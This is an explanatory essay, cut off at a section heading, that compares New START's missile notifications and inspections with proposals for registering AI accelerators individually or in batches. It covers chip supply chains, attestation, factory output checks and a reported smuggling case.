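# Reporting the movement of AI accelerators: from hundreds of missile launchers to millions of chips

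## How missile launchers were tracked, and how AI accelerators differ

AI accelerators are processors built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of these chips working together, so writers on international AI agreements often start from the hardware. A state that knows how many accelerators another state holds, and where, knows roughly how much AI development that state could carry out. No treaty limits or counts accelerators today. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study of US export controls, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue that any future agreement would need credible monitoring, and that chips are hard to trace or recover once they have gone astray.

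Nuclear arms control offers a working model of such monitoring. For twelve years, under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia told each other when individual missiles, launchers and bombers moved or changed status. Each party sent a notification for a single event, such as a transfer, a change of status or a destruction, and periodically sent a declaration of everything it held on a given date. The launchers numbered under two thousand and belonged to two governments, whereas private companies ship accelerators by the million. How much of the method could carry over depends on what the treaty's messages did and on what happens to an accelerator between the factory and the data center.

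### What the two governments told each other

The United States and Russia signed New START (the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It covered land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), each side could have at most 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether in use or not. A launcher was a silo, a missile-carrying vehicle or a submarine's launch tube.

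The treaty's verification began with a shared database. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes it as a record of the numbers, types and locations of everything the treaty limited. Both governments had to submit their first data by 22 March 2011, about six weeks after the treaty took effect, and then update all of it every six months. According to US State Department slides, these twice-yearly exchanges covered facilities, the number and location of weapons, and the total number of warheads. Each side also stated how many warheads were on the missiles at each base open to inspection.

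Between declarations, the two countries kept the database current by sending each other notifications, of which the State Department counted 43 types. These passed through each country's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a government office that exists to pass such messages quickly. Each new declaration could then be checked against the previous one and the notifications sent since. For example, if a base declares 50 missiles in March, and notifications over the summer report two missiles leaving for repair and one arriving, the September declaration must show 49. If it shows 50, somebody has made a mistake or hidden a movement, and the other side knows which base to ask about.

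This bookkeeping works only if both sides can tell one missile from another, so every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Without identifiers, a party could report one missile's departure and secretly put another in its place, and the totals would still match.

The message forms, which the US Department of Defense publishes, show how little each notification contained. Format 3, the general form for a change in the data, had fields for the type of item, the name and coordinates of the place, the identifiers of the items affected, the change in number, the new total and the date. Every message also had a code for the sending government, the year and a running number, and a reference field linked it to any earlier message about the same matter. Under a separate procedure, a government could query an unclear message and the sender had to clarify it. The running number had four digits,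 which limited each side to 9,999 messages a year, but neither side came close to that limit.

### One missile from factory to destruction

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* specified when each kind of weapon became subject to its rules. A submarine-launched ballistic missile became subject to them when it first left a production facility, and a silo when builders first installed and closed its door. Each item then stayed in the treaty's accounts until its owner removed it by an agreed procedure.

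Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a solid-fueled ICBM left the Votkinsk factory, and again when the missile reached its destination. The advance notice told American satellite operators when and where to look. Later events in the missile's life led to messages like those below, which assume one trip for repair and an elimination on the ground.

| Event | Message | Main fields |
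|---|---|---|
| The missile leaves the factory | Format 9 | Type, identifier, factory, date of exit |
| It arrives at a base or storage site | Format 3 | New location, identifier under "non-deployed", new total |
| Crews load it into a launcher | Format 3 | Identifier now under "deployed" |
| It goes out for repair and comes back | Format 3, twice | Place, status and date each time |
| Crews remove it for good | Format 3 | Identifier back under "non-deployed" |
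| The owner plans to destroy it | Format 21 | Place and scheduled date |
| Destruction begins | Format 22 | Date and procedure |
| Destruction ends | Format 23 | Date of completion and, where relevant, coordinates of a viewing site |

That makes nine messages over a life that can last decades. If the missile had ended in a test flight, a launch notification (Format 15) would have replaced the three messages about destruction. It would have given the planned date, the launch area and details of where the reentry vehicles would come down. Most of the nine messages are routine, and a missile sitting in its silo caused none for long stretches.

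Each side could check the entries through eighteen short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections of ICBM, submarine and air bases, and eight were "Type Two" inspections of facilities that held only non-deployed systems. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) were on each missile deployed there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles. The hosts could cover the cones to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

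Inspectors checked the warhead count on at most ten missiles a year, out of several hundred. These checks were still useful because the hosts could not know in advance which missile the inspectors would pick, so any false entry might be exposed. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024, the State Department gives this deterrent effect as one reason the inspections mattered.

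### How many messages, and how they stopped

When the treaty took effect, the United States had 1,124 deployed and non-deployed launchers, including bombers, and Russia had 865, for a total of 1,989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. In the first year, the two countries exchanged about 1,800 notifications and each carried out all eighteen of its inspections, the magazine reported, citing a State Department release. The American Security Project, a Washington research group, said the notifications covered the disposition, deployment and repair of weapons, and that there were 28 percent more of them than in a comparable period under the earlier START treaty.

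The pace of notifications rose somewhat later, even as the arsenals shrank. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* counts 17,516 notifications and 294 inspections by early 2019, or nearly 2,200 notifications a year over eight years. In the same period, the two countries together cut 429 launchers, leaving 1,560.

The exchanges ended in stages. Russia had refused to host inspections since 2022. On 28 February 2023 it notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and that day it stopped sending data and notifications. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own March 2023 data update and, from 1 June, its notifications.

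The State Department's report for 2024 states with high confidence that Russia did not engage in any large-scale activity above the limits, a judgement that satellites and other national means of observation could still support. But the department could not determine whether Russia had stayed under 1,550 deployed warheads all year, because Russia had been close to the limit at its last declaration and might have gone slightly over it. The report is one party's account of the other's breach, and the dispute over fault remains. Either way, outside observation gave only a rough upper bound, and both sides had relied on notifications and inspections for a more precise count.

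In September 2025 Russia proposed that it and the United States keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### From silicon wafer to data center

No single organization follows an accelerator through its whole life. Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. A contract manufacturer, usually Taiwan's TSMC, etches the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts them into individual processors, or dies. Other companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The accelerator becomes a single object that can be numbered only when a packaging plant joins the dies and memory on a common base. Even then, whoever keeps the register would have to decide what counts as one item, since one of Nvidia's Blackwell packages, for example, holds two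 large dies.

Finished accelerators are mounted on boards, which go into servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe several routes from there to the buyer. Some customers buy directly from the designer. Others go to a company that builds servers, such as Dell, Gigabyte or Super Micro, or buy through a distributor or reseller. The few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to the final customer. They usually sell to resellers, which are numerous, often small and scattered around the world. The last company in the chain installs the machines and is often a cloud provider that rents out their computing power. Google's TPUs long took a shorter route, from Google's manufacturing partners to Google's own data centers, but in 2026 they are also going on sale to outside customers such as the AI company Anthropic.

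Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. The US also claims jurisdiction over foreign resellers, but its rules are hard to enforce abroad, since following the goods would require access to foreign companies' records and perhaps inspections on foreign soil. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the full paper trail of every chip "would simply not be feasible", and propose tracing a random sample instead.

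Some of the treaty's procedures already have partial counterparts for AI accelerators. US exporters must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave the country. This resembles a treaty notification, but for most destinations the US government has no declaration of holdings to compare it with. Export filings show the total shipped over the years, but not what a given site holds now. The exception is a group of approved foreign data centers, called "validated end users", which must keep inventory logs and report every six months, the same interval as under New START.

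### The world stock, in chips and in H100-equivalents

No government publishes a count of the world's accelerators. The fullest public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that uses company accounts, chip makers' statements, analysts' reports and news coverage, and includes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026), a business newsletter, gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025. The newsletter is a secondary source, so its figure is useful mainly as a sign that the order of magnitude is right.

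An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Converting a quantity of another chip to this unit means dividing that chip's specified peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so one million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch calls the measure an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specification.

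Capacity and objects are easy to confuse, but a reporting scheme must keep them distinct. A limit on AI development would probably apply to computing capacity, since that determines what a country can train, while a notification would cover a physical object being shipped or installed. New START's warhead count also differed from the physical weapons. The treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry sixteen to twenty weapons, because neither side normally kept weapons on board and inspectors would have found none to count.

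Epoch's power figure allows a rough estimate of how many physical accelerators lie behind the 15 million. The chips it tracks would together draw more than 10 gigawatts at their rated maximum power. If the average rating were 700 watts, that of an H100, 10 gigawatts would correspond to about 14 million chips. At an average of 1,000 watts, which newer models reach or exceed, it would be 10 million, and at 500 watts, 20 million. There were thus probably between 10 and 20 million chips at the start of 2026, and three more quarters of deliveries have since added to that. Twenty million is a usable round estimate of the present stock, but many of Epoch's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and its total leaves out smaller makers and does not subtract retired chips.

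The stock is also young. Epoch AI estimates that world capacity tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year had been added during it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the Nvidia B300, a recent model, already accounts for most of the capacity that Nvidia sells, while the H100 had fallen below a tenth of the company's AI revenue by the time of Epoch's release.

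### The treaty's rate applied to twenty million items

New START produced 1,800 notifications in its first year for 1,989 launchers, or about 0.9 per launcher. At the same rate, 20 million accelerators would generate about 18 million notifications a year, or roughly 50,000 a day, compared with about five a day under the treaty.

The result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Many of the 1,800 messages reported movements of missiles, which the treaty tracked separately from launchers, and others announced flight tests, exercises, inspectors' travel or new types of weapon. Excluding these would lower the rate per launcher, but using a later year would raise it. In early 2019 there were about 2,200 notifications a year for 1,560 launchers, or 1.4 each. At that rate, 20 million accelerators would generate 28 million messages a year, or nearly 77,000 a day.

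Accelerators also move in a different pattern from missiles. An installed server may stay in its rack for years without requiring a message, but on its way there an accelerator can change hands several times within a few months. If manufacturers deliver ten million accelerators in a year, and each is transferred four times between the packaging plant and its final owner, there are 40 million transfers to report, not counting any moves after installation. However, one message can cover many items. Format 9 already had a field for the number of missiles leaving the factory and a list for their identifiers, and a single message could list a shipment of several hundred servers in the same way.

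Computers could easily handle 50,000 messages a day, which is less than one per second. The strain would fall on the people who read, query and check the messages. If one message in a thousand were unclear enough to need a question to the sender, officials would face 50 diplomatic queries a day, ten times the daily rate of all messages in New START's first year. Inspections would be even harder to scale up. In that first year the two sides together made 36, one for every 55 launchers. The same proportion for 20 million accelerators would mean about 360,000 inspections a year. No agreement would need anything near that many, because inspectors visit sites rather than individual items, and a large data center can hold more than 100,000 accelerators. But the sampling would be far thinner than the treaty's, and it would work only where the accelerators sit in a limited number of known places.

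### What changes besides the number

The state that owned a missile launcher also used it, kept the records on it and was party to the treaty. When Russia notified the United States of a movement, the Russian armed forces had ordered that movement and already had a record of it. Accelerators belong to companies, so a government that promised to report them would first have to learn about them from someone else. Concentrated ownership makes this easier. Epoch AI finds that at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the capacity it tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Such companies run large sites and need their own inventories. But the remaining 29 percent amounts to more than four million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch's January total, and is spread over an unknown number of holders in many countries.

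Resale can repeatedly change who holds an accelerator, whereas ICBMs have no lawful second-hand market. The treaty had a form for transfers to a third state, but those transfers were acts of government. Accelerators can pass between resellers under ordinary commercial contracts, and the register would track them only if every seller filed, including those with the most to gain from not filing.

Missiles are also much larger than accelerators. A Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, is about 18 meters long and weighs more than 30 tonnes, and moving one takes special vehicles and an armed convoy. A person can carry an accelerator in a bag. An accelerator's identity is also easier to fake, at least to the eye. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved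 showing inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers after the real machines had gone. A dummy ICBM in a silo would have taken much more work to make, and inspectors would have known roughly what to measure.

New START could also use slow procedures because its launcher total changed slowly, falling by about a fifth in eight years. Accelerators generally last several years, though exactly how long is disputed, before their owners scrap them, sell them or strip them for parts. Retirements barely affect today's total because recent deliveries are so large, but they would matter for a register, which must record the end of each item's life as well as its beginning. For each missile destroyed, New START used three messages and, where relevant, a viewing site. The United States eliminated six Minuteman IIIs in 2024. A world with 20 million accelerators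 and a service life of five years would retire about four million a year, and any chip retired without a record would stay on the register even though nobody could find it.

Finally, satellites provided an independent check on the treaty's messages. Silos do not move, submarines return to known ports, and the notice given before a missile left Votkinsk let satellites watch it leave. The United States could therefore still put bounds on Russia's arsenal in 2024, after the messages had stopped. Satellite images can also show a large data center under construction, with its cooling plant and power lines, and the building's size gives some idea of its capacity. But they cannot show which accelerators are inside, or reveal a few thousand of them on pallets in an ordinary warehouse. Checking a report about those pallets would require either someone to open the warehouse or chips that could provide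 evidence of their own location.

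## The case for reporting every accelerator by serial number

Anyone who opened that warehouse could check the report only if it identified each accelerator inside. A report of 2,000 accelerators fits any 2,000 accelerators, including some that the owner trucked in that morning from an undeclared site. New START closed this gap with a unique identifier on every missile. Several writers on AI agreements propose the same for chips, with a register that tracks each accelerator from the factory to the scrapyard.

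### Earlier proposals for a register

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to enforce limits on large training runs. Accelerators would save occasional snapshots of their work, and the developer would later have to show that each snapshot came from a training run that followed the rules. The scheme needed a directory of who owned which chips, because otherwise a developer could hand over accurate records for some of its accelerators and leave out the rest. That year Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed using a register for a narrower purpose, to catch chips smuggled to China.

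Before the 2024 presidential election, the research group Convergence Analysis examined a possible US register of accelerators. It considered registration at the factory easy, because Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95 percent of the market and the government would need the cooperation of only two or three companies. Reporting of later transfers looked much harder. The United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves, and could do so only by stretching its export rules and threatening to cut off companies that refused. The group expected allies to object. The market has widened since then. Google now sells TPUs to outside customers, and Huawei, which makes accelerators in China, has no reason to report them to the US government. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US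 export-control agency, set up a central register.

### Tracking chips instead of data centers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the fullest argument for tracking the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart consider an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, where a government that cheats might spend billions of dollars on a secret project. Each country would report which of its data centers hold AI chips, count the chips, and keep an up-to-date register of their owners and locations. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of the registered chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have such a register running in less than a year.

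They doubt that looking for undeclared data centers would work instead. Their main reason is distributed training, in which several distant sites work on one model. If it works well enough across many small sites, twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could replace one with 100,000. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and they count about 500 data centers worldwide that already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A government could also put the chips in an existing building or power them with a naval reactor. Special cooling equipment might reveal some sites, but some H100s are air-cooled. Power draw also becomes a weaker clue over time, because performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. After three years, 1.5 megawatts would power the computing capacity that needed 6 at the start.

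Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, which Scher and Thiergart cite as evidence that the method can work at large scale. But Google joined those sites with its own fast network, and hidden sites might have slower links, so the estimate of twenty small sites is still a forecast. Scher and Thiergart also write that a state could easily hide each group of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". If small sites are that hard to find, an agreement has to control who gets the chips, which is the main use of a register.

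They also argue that a rule about data centers would cover the wrong things. More than 80 percent of data-center power was used for work other than AI, according to a 2024 estimate they cite, and some of the buildings house governments' classified networks, where no government wants foreign inspectors. Inspectors who did get in would be looking for AI chips anyway. AI's share has surely risen since that estimate, given that world AI capacity tripled during 2025, but a rule covering every large data center would still include many that hold no accelerators.

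Finally, new accelerators are easiest to count before they leave the supply chain, because fewer than twenty fabrication plants make the most advanced chips, while tens of thousands of buildings worldwide are data centers. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centers, and they accept that monitoring them might be enough for a country regulating its own companies. They recommend tracking chips because, in an agreement between rivals, the inspected country may be good at hiding things.

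### From fabrication to installation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors a long international halt to the development of AI much more capable than humans. Their draft treaty would create a technical body, answerable at first to the United States and China, to oversee the world's AI chips.

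Article VI of the draft would have the technical body track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. The body would monitor fabrication of the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside it), then testing, packaging and assembly. A plant where the body could not do this tracking would have to stop making AI chips until tracking was possible. The draft would normally allow sales between member states, which the body would record, but not sales to outsiders. The council above the technical body could also cap annual production to prevent members from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

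The proposal's strength comes mostly from its rule on stopping production. Under New START, the Votkinsk factory could operate whether or not inspectors were satisfied. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty came closer, since inspectors could watch a factory's perimeter continuously and weigh, or in some cases x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent but concede that chips are harder to inspect, because nobody can tell what a chip does from its appearance. Inspectors would have to look for features such as large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and circuits built for matrix multiplication.

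Even this draft does not require an entry for every accelerator. Article V sets up a register for chips in clusters above a small threshold, but governments need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of chips outside those clusters. Scher and colleagues considered requiring formal registration of all chips and left it out, partly because they expect few to remain unaccounted for after governments have cataloged the clusters. A full register would go further than the strictest treaty text so far. Its supporters have to show that the additional entries would be accurate enough to justify the effort.

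### What an entry would hold

An entry needs an identifier, the model of accelerator, the owner, the site, the date of the last change and a status such as "in transit", "in service", "under repair" or "destroyed". The identifier is the hardest to choose, because the same piece of silicon sits inside several objects, each with its own number.

| Object | What it contains | When its number stops pointing to the same chip |
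|---|---|---|
| Package | Processor dies and memory on one base | Only if someone forges the identity or replaces the package |
| Module | One package on a circuit board, in the usual case | When a workshop moves the package to another board |
| Server | Often eight modules | When technicians swap a failed module |
| Rack | Up to 72 accelerators in Nvidia's Blackwell racks | When technicians swap any server in it |

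The package is the best choice for the permanent identifier. It is the smallest unit that works as an accelerator, it is assembled at a single plant, and it is rarely taken apart afterwards. A Blackwell package with two dies would count as one item. Each package's entry would link to the numbers of its module, server and rack, so an owner who moves a rack could report one number and the register would update all 72 entries. When a technician replaces a module, only two links would change.

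Suppose a packaging plant in Taiwan finishes an accelerator in March and creates its entry. A server builder buys it in April, so the owner and site change, and in May the builder links it to a server. A cloud company takes delivery in June and reports the machine in service in July. Two years later the accelerator fails, goes to a workshop and comes back. Three years after that, the cloud company sells it to a university, which eventually scraps it. That makes nine messages in perhaps seven years, as many as the missile in the treaty example needed over a much longer life.

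### Twenty million entries

Six fields and three links fit into 500 bytes, about as much text as a short paragraph. Twenty million entries would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The history needs more storage. If factories produce ten million accelerators a year, and each has a creation entry, four transfers and an installation, that makes 60 million events. Four million retirements and a guess of six million repairs, resales and moves bring the total to 70 million. If the register kept a full copy of every report, with the sender's and receiver's digital signatures, at 2,000 bytes per event, it would grow by 140 gigabytes a year. Ten years of records would take 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. The 70 million events exceed the number of messages implied by New START's rate because each chip is counted separately, even when one message covers hundreds.

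Storage is therefore no obstacle, and governments already keep serial-number registers of medicines, tobacco and radioactive sources. But a register is useless if its entries are false, and an accelerator's entry can stop matching the device in several ways.

### Repairs, resales and old stock

Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research facility, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. Across 20 million accelerators, that rate would mean 90,000 replacements a year. The rate is based on about five replacements a year at one center, so commercial fleets could differ widely. That many reports would be easy to handle, but an owner who wanted to divert working chips could declare them broken and ship them out with the real failures. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip would count as a working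 one until the technical body certified its destruction. Repair figures could also help inspectors detect diversion. If one site of 100,000 accelerators reported 450 failures a year and a similar site reported 3,000, inspectors would have reason to ask where the extra chips went.

Resale is a harder problem because a sale enters the register only if somebody reports it. A seller could also invent a buyer to explain a missing chip. The usual remedy is to hold the seller responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms the transfer, which works in countries that enforce the rule. Avellar and Grunewald would like a US register to cover re-exports from third countries too, but they doubt that every government and reseller would cooperate. If a chip were resold in a country outside the scheme, the register would still list its last honest owner. Inspectors would at least know whom to ask, even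 if that owner did not know where the chip was.

A register would also have to cover the accelerators bought before it existed, which at present means all of them. Scher and Thiergart admit that the start could be quite difficult, since no authority has kept track of the millions already in use. The few large companies that own most of the capacity could supply their inventories. For the rest, governments could work back from warranty claims and the sales records of designers, server builders and distributors. Each unexplained gap would be either a lost record or a hidden chip, and after two or three resales an investigator may not be able to tell which.

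The problem of chips that predate the register shrinks as the total stock grows. If world capacity only doubled each year, those chips would make up an eighth of it after three years, even if owners retired none of them. But a government planning to cheat could buy heavily during the negotiations, and a longer gap between the announcement of a register and its first day would leave more chips outside it.

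### When the label is genuine and the machine is not

An entry can also be correct in every field while the machine it describes is somewhere else. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the charges in the Super Micro case in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that the three defendants, one of them a co-founder of the server builder, used a company in Southeast Asia as the buyer on paper for about $2.5 billion of servers and sent large numbers of them to China without a license. When Super Micro's compliance staff came to check, they allegedly saw thousands of non-working replicas. Some of these, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached, were allegedly set out again for an inspection by the U.S. Department of Commerce.

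Prosecutors say that the group diverted servers worth at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so $510 million would buy about 16,000 of them. The true number of accelerators diverted is probably lower, because the servers' value includes other components.

One of the three defendants, a contractor, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express, in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two remain allegations. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the third defendant is a fugitive, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

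A register would not have exposed a scheme like this without a better inspection. Its entries would have placed the right serial numbers at the right warehouse, and an inspector who compared stickers with entries would have found a match. Any count that relies on printed numbers has this weakness, whether governments report single chips or whole shipments. But a register of individual chips can give inspectors a list of identities to test in some other way.

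### Asking the chip instead of reading the sticker

Some accelerators, including the H100, contain a private key, a secret number unique to that chip. In a procedure called attestation, an inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the matching public key. A replica cannot produce a valid signature, and the signature of a different genuine chip would not match. If the register used the public key as the permanent identifier and kept the printed serial number for convenience, copying a sticker would no longer be enough to pass off one chip as another.

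The machine has to be running for this. The replicas in the Super Micro case did not work, so asking to switch on a few would have exposed them. The inspector would also need to disconnect the machine from outside networks, or a dummy could pass the question to the real chip in another country and relay the answer. Remote checks address the same trick by timing the chip's reply.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend serial numbers for a first screening and attestation for confirmation, since attestation takes more time. Inspectors would need to check only a sample. If a tenth of the entries at a site are false, a random sample of 30 chips has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one false entry. If one in a hundred is false, a 95 percent chance requires about 300 chips. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the site, so 300 checks would be enough even for 100,000 accelerators.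 But the inspector must pick the chips at random from a complete list, which is the best practical argument for recording each one. An inspector who knows only that a warehouse should hold 2,000 accelerators can count boxes but cannot ask for a particular chip.

The same list would allow checks without a visit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would also have to watch for replicas. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation. They would begin in a few countries with a high risk of diversion. An international agreement would need neutral offices for these checks, since China would be unlikely to send its accelerators to an American embassy.

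A government could defeat attestation by extracting a chip's key and putting it into another device, which would then pass as the registered chip. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable states, and they estimate that better ones would take at least two years to develop. Every chip has its own key, so a thief who had to take chips apart would gain only one false identity from each. A design flaw that let someone read out keys through software would be far worse. Today's keys are probably already a serious obstacle for smugglers and resellers, but an agreement between major powers could not yet rely on them alone.

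### Counting at the factory

A government might fool inspectors in data centers it controls, but it would have a harder time falsifying the records of foreign suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips are made with a process that probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

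These companies' output limits how many accelerators can be made. If a model uses eight stacks of memory and the memory makers have delivered eight million stacks for it, packaging plants cannot have finished more than one million accelerators. The processor plant's wafer count provides a separate check. If each silicon wafer has room for 60 dies and the model uses two, a million accelerators need at least 33,334 wafers. Inspectors could compare both figures with the new entries in the register. Anyone making unregistered accelerators would have to consistently falsify the accounts of several companies in different countries.

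The comparison is not exact, because some dies fail their tests and some packages fail during assembly. If nobody checked the parts that plants write off as faulty, good ones might leave with them, so inspectors would have to count the scrap too. Manufacturers also treat their failure rates as trade secrets. Still, inspectors would need access to a few dozen plants at most, while accelerators end up in thousands of places.

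Most of the processors come from Taiwan, which could not simply sign a treaty that China had joined. Scher and colleagues point to the nuclear inspections that Taiwan already accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's own chip industry, which is smaller than Taiwan's but growing, is a bigger difficulty. The records of TSMC and the Korean memory makers would reveal little about processors and memory that China made for itself, so inspectors would have to work inside Chinese plants. Until Beijing agreed to that, the factory count would be more reliable for countries that import their accelerators than for China, the country most able to make its own outside the register.

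## The case for reporting accelerators in batches

Every accelerator can be recorded without a separate message for each one. Server builders deliver whole racks, large customers order tens of thousands of accelerators at a time, and carriers load them by the pallet. A government could report each group as one entry, with a quantity and a single identifier, and leave the list of individual chips with the company that holds them.

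The AI proposals described so far use either the single chip or the cluster as their unit, and none works out batch reporting in detail. The rules for it would have to come from another field. The most developed rules are in nuclear accounting, where governments have reported uranium and plutonium in batches for decades.

### How nuclear accounting uses the batch

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) defines a batch as a portion of material that an operator handles as one unit for accounting, and whose composition and quantity fit a single set of specifications or measurements. A batch can be a single cylinder of uranium hexafluoride or 20 drums of uranium oxide. All the items in a batch must share the same physical and chemical form, the same kind of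 container and the same irradiation status. The operator, the national authority and the IAEA agree in advance what a typical batch will be at each plant.

They also agree on the area where the operator accounts for the material, usually the whole plant. The operator reports batches that enter or leave this area, but not moves within it. If a data center were one such area, technicians could move servers between halls without telling any government.

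When a batch crosses the boundary, the state sends the IAEA an inventory change report. The model form, the IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017), has fields for the type of change (such as a foreign receipt or a domestic shipment), its date, the shipper, the receiver, the batch name, the number of items, the material and its weight. A report of a receipt also gives the shipper's name for the batch, which links the receipt to the shipment. Most of these fields would work unchanged for accelerators. The chip model would replace the description of the material, and computing capacity in H100-equivalents would replace the weight.

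The nuclear deadline would suit accelerators less well. States have until 30 days after the end of the month in which a change occurs to report it, so a shipment on 1 March need not be reported until 30 April. In those two months, a pallet of servers could pass through three resellers. States must also notify the IAEA before international transfers, and an agreement on accelerators would probably need the same rule for sales across borders.

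Private companies already work under these rules. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inventory change reports*, a federal regulation, requires licensed companies to identify each batch, the date of the change and, as appropriate, the shipper and the recipient. A company that receives certain nuclear material from abroad fills in the supplier's half of the form as well as its own. The American record of both ends of the transfer then comes from one company, so the IAEA compares it with what the exporting country reported and sends governments the results twice a year.

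### When sender and receiver disagree

Nuclear plants often find that a delivery weighs slightly more or less than the shipper recorded. The receiving plant still enters the shipper's figure in its books, then reports the gap as a separate entry, called a shipper/receiver difference, dated the day the plant established it. Both entries stay on record. The plant must investigate any significant difference, and in extreme cases the IAEA receives a special report.

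When nuclear material is shipped as powder or liquid, some disagreement between the sender's and receiver's figures is normal, because no two scales agree exactly. The IAEA does not normally expect such differences for reactor fuel, which arrives in whole assemblies that staff can count. Accelerators can also be counted, so if a distributor reports sending 2,000 and the buyer reports receiving 1,992, measurement error cannot explain the missing eight. Eight accelerators would fill one typical server, and the distributor, the carrier or the buyer ought to know what became of it.

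The comparison exposes theft and carelessness but not collusion. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the company listed as the buyer of the servers was part of the scheme. Such a buyer would confirm every shipment in full.

### The quantities that export papers already record

Several people already record how many accelerators leave the United States. The exporter enters a quantity and an end user in its license application. An electronic filing called Electronic Export Information precedes each shipment, and BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can see it but the public cannot. The airline issues an air waybill, or the shipping line issues a bill of lading, describing the cargo and the parties. The warehouse at the destination writes a receiving report.

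Avellar and Grunewald propose that an auditor, the exporter's own compliance staff or BIS check these papers against one another. Different parties produce the documents, so a discrepancy between any two is a reason to ask questions. But a carrier usually counts crates and copies the shipper's description of their contents, so two of the papers may rely on the same count. Papers can also be forged. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low and expect them to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

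Export papers also usually stop at the first foreign buyer. Batch reporting would continue the same kind of record after that sale. The buyer would confirm the batch and file again when it sold, split or scrapped any of it.

### A laboratory between Taiwan and China

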